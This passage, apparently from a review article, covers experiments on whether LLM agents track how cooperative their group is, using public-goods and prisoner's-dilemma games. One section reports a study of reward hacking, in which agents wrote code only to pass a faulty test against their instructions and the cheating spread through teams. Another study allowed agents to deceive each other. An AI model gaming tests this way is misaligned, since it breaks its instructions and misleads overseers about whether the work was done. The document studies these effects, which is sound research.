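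The standard prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach the target and did not specify the player's goal, so a model could have read it as an instruction to contribute. Neutral wording alone made little difference. When the prompt also included the statement that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at only 10 percent risk. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk (7.7 units) than at high risk (20.1).

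### Responses to scripted partners

Because a model could ignore the risk and still respond to its group, Huynh and colleagues also put a single model in a group with five scripted players. These players always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's previous average. For every model except Grok, the partners' fixed amount explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what the model gave, while risk explained at most 5 percent.

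These models responded to the other players, but not all of them needed to judge how cooperative those players were. Gemini gave its usual 2 units a round until the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. It could do this by adding up past contributions, without predicting future ones.

With partners who always gave 4, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units before the pool reached the target, while Gemini gave 10.9. The most likely explanation is that Luna predicted its partners would keep giving and used that prediction to free ride. If so, this is the clearest case in the experiment of a model estimating how cooperative its group was.

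Qwen and Grok kept giving after the outcome was settled. With partners who always gave 4, Grok gave another 16.2 units after the pool had reached the target. No belief about the partners would justify these extra contributions, but the game didn't display the running total, so some of them may have been arithmetic mistakes.

### Why success among copies shows little

Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game. Each copy could have been following the rule "always give 2", since 6 × 2 × 10 is exactly 120, or it could have given 2 because it correctly predicted that the others would. We can't tell which from these games, because the partners never do anything that the model wouldn't do itself.

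A model's success rate also depends on which other models are in the group. When one copy of Qwen replaced one of the six copies of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool 2 units short. Nothing in the first nine rounds indicated that Qwen would do this, so the result doesn't show that Gemini misread it. Groups of Claude Haiku did better with Qwen because they tended to give slightly more than they needed to.

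Groups can also reach similar levels of cooperation when their members follow different rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, but its copies differed from each other much less than people did. When each player had four neighbours, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 0.07 for the copies and 0.17 for people. The copies also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

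Agents may respond to each other even when their contributions don't fall over time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told models from an older open family, Qwen 2.5, what the other players gave on average. The largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. Human conditional cooperators respond by a similar amount. The smallest model in this test gave only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more. Yet when four copies of a model played ten rounds together, contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

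Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs during the game. But contributions can rise even if every player follows the others closely. Suppose that each player gives:

contribution = 5 + 0.57 × others' last average contribution

If everyone starts at 10 tokens, contributions rise to 10.7, then 11.1, and settle near 11.6. To find out whether the agents were following each other, an experimenter would have to make some players give less and see whether the rest gave less too.

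### Adding steadfast cooperators

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed some of a group's members in this way in *SODE*, using five small open models. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions helpfully.

Five copies of a model formed a society, and every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma before the whole cycle repeated. In some societies, two of the five agents had prompts to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Agents could see their current match so far and an anonymous record of earlier matches, so they could work out how cooperative the society was, but not which member they were facing.

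When two agents in the group always cooperated, the other agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned. In a separate test, each model played against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative.

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners (points) | Change with two steadfast cooperators (points) |
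|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +7 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −11.5 |

The agents may have been responding to individual partners rather than to the society as a whole. An ordinary agent plays four others, so with two steadfast cooperators in the society, half its matches are against them. If it cooperated 18 points more in those matches and the same in the rest, its average would rise by 9 points. Qwen and DeepSeek, which responded most to how a single partner treated them, also had the largest increases. Llama cooperated less with generous partners, and also less in societies with more cooperators. Gemma is the only model that doesn't fit this explanation.

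One way to check would be to look at the first round of each match after the first cycle, when the agent has seen nothing of its current partner and can use only the anonymous record. If it cooperates more when that record is more cooperative, it must be using information about the society.

Some of the models' written reasoning also shows how an agent can estimate how cooperative its partner is and still defect. In one match against a scripted partner, Qwen estimated from past rounds that its partner cooperated about half the time. It then calculated that defecting had the higher expected score for a single round. As with Albarracin and colleagues' selfish agents, this was true however likely the partner was to cooperate, so the estimate made no difference. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's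 cooperation with generous and with exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder contained no information about the partner, so it probably changed how Qwen used its estimate.

### Groups that elect a leader

Agents may also learn about their group from someone who reports on it. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups, mostly of eight agents, that harvested a shared resource. The resource regrew after each harvest unless the agents had taken nearly all of it. In some groups, four agents with assigned personalities, ranging from altruistic to competitive, stood for election, and the others voted on their plans. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6 percent longer.

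Voters mostly chose candidates that put the group first, but they were judging written plans. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it then reported to the others. In half the runs, the prompt allowed agents to deceive each other. A voter that took less after hearing the report might have believed it or just followed the leader's plan. Faulkner and colleagues analysed harvests, votes and discussions, which don't show how much an agent expected the others to take.

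The groups also had different members. In an eight-agent group with elections, four of the agents had assigned personalities, and some of these four harvested so little that they would have helped preserve the resource even if nobody had followed them.

### When a teammate gets away with cheating

An agent that cheats on a task after seeing others do so may have drawn a conclusion about what its group accepts, although cheating isn't the same as free riding. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted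 as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's code, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

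An agent that sees a cheat being accepted might conclude that cheating is normal in its team. It might also pick up the cheat as a method that works, or decide that the real task is to pass the tests.

There is good evidence that agents changed how they understood the task. When Vaid told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammates to learn from. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty. Cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent in Luna. The note didn't change what the teammates had done, so an agent that was only following them should have kept cheating.

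Agents also learned how to cheat from the examples they saw. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. So most of the effect didn't depend on the cheat coming from another group member.

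A norm could explain the difference between 72 and 84, but other results suggest that the agents weren't estimating how common cheating was. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating in GPT-5.6 Terra from 17 to 58 percent, and three raised it only to 68 percent. A single example is enough to reveal a method or show what the system accepts, but it is much weaker evidence of what is normal in a team. By contrast, some people in the traffic-light experiment obeyed only if enough others did.

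Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and nothing marked a cheat as accepted. Even so, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating can therefore spread through a large group without any member knowing how widespread it is.

Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating as long as the system hadn't accepted the cheat. In one experiment with no labels in the record, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 82 percent of the agents who were warned cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 20 percent did if the cheat had no label. The warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule, so it might have worked by telling agents what their teammates approved of or by reminding them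 of their instructions.

To test for a norm more directly, an experimenter could tell agents how many teammates had cheated on other problems, without showing them any code or saying what the system accepted. The experimenter could then ask each agent how many teammates it expected to cheat on the next problem, and check whether agents that gave higher estimates cheated more.

### People in a group with an AI member

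People in a group with an AI agent may respond to what the group does or to the fact that one member is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, separated the two in an online public goods game with 236 people. Each group had three people and a simple computer program that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

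Players had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to each player. After each round they saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not who had given what. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. When the others' average contribution was 10 tokens higher in one round, people gave about 1.4 tokens more in the next, and this link was about equally strong under both labels.

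Mutzner and colleagues tested whether any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens in either direction, to check that they hadn't missed one. They estimated that people gave 0.4 fewer tokens with an "AI" in the group, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more.

The label could still have had a somewhat larger effect over the whole game. The test appears to hold constant what everyone gave in the previous round, so it would leave out any part of the label's effect that came through those earlier contributions. In the fitted model, a direct effect of 3.75 tokens a round would build up to about 6, which is outside the 5-token margin. The model also doesn't account for people in the same group influencing each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers had not preregistered this test, and 19 percent of participants said they had doubted the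 description of their group, though leaving them out didn't change the main result.

The program's behavior also made surprisingly little difference to how much people gave. If the three people gave 40 tokens each, they would see a total of 220 with the program that gave everything and 120 with the one that gave nothing. That difference is hard to miss, yet people's contributions largely overlapped in the two conditions. Based on the link between people's giving and the others' previous giving, we would expect people's contributions to differ by about 7 tokens, which an experiment with roughly 26 groups per program could have failed to detect.

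This matters because the program's behaviour was the only part of the group's cooperativeness that the researchers controlled. The link between people's giving and the others' previous giving is weaker evidence that people were responding to the group, because it could also come from payoff-based learning, since people earned more when the others gave more.

People knew how cooperative their group had been. After the game, their median estimate of what the others had given was 40.8 tokens, and the true median was 41.0. But they had just seen ten totals, so they could answer from memory without predicting anything.

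The finding about labels may not apply when people can see what the AI gave, or when most of the group are machines. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

### What an evaluation would need to vary

To find out whether an agent perceives how cooperative its group is, experimenters have to change how its partners behave and keep everything else the same. Scripted players are useful because the experimenter decides what they do. They could give a lot for several rounds and then stop, which would show how quickly the agent notices. They could also swap contributions, which leaves the total the same and so shouldn't affect an agent that tracks only the group's cooperativeness.

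The incentives should vary too. As Huynh and colleagues' results show, the prompt should say whose payoff matters, and some games should make contributing pointless. Experimenters should also change familiar games so that the published result is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with a bargaining game in which players accept or reject an offer. When rejecting an offer guaranteed 40 points, a player interested only in points should have rejected anything lower and accepted anything higher. Only one of the 12 open models in the study did so.

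Feedback is harder to control with language models than with people. Burton-Chellew and Guérin could show people only their earnings or only the contributions, but a capable model can easily calculate one from the other. An experimenter could instead use a fee or a bonus to change an agent's earnings independently of the contributions. In the standard four-player game, an agent earns 4 tokens more if the others give 10 more between them. A fee of 4 tokens would cancel that gain, and a bonus of 4 tokens would produce the same gain when the others give no more than before.

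| Kind of agent | Others give more, but a fee keeps earnings the same | Others give the same, but a bonus raises earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a fixed amount | No change | No change |
| Learns only from its earnings | No change | May change |
| Responds to the group's cooperativeness | Changes | No change |

An agent that perceives how cooperative the group is but doesn't care would look like one that gives a fixed amount. The experimenter should therefore also ask the agent how much it expects the others to give in the next round. Huynh and colleagues asked questions about payoffs in separate calls to the model, so the answers never entered the game. The same method would work for questions about partners.

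These tests need many repetitions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varied the make-up of ten-agent groups, whether contributions were public, and whether agents knew how long the game would last, but ran only three games for each combination. Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. In Bin Tareaf's study, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less when the prompt listed the two actions in the opposite order. If an agent gives more to a cooperative group than to an uncooperative one, the experimenter should check that the difference remains after rewording the prompt.
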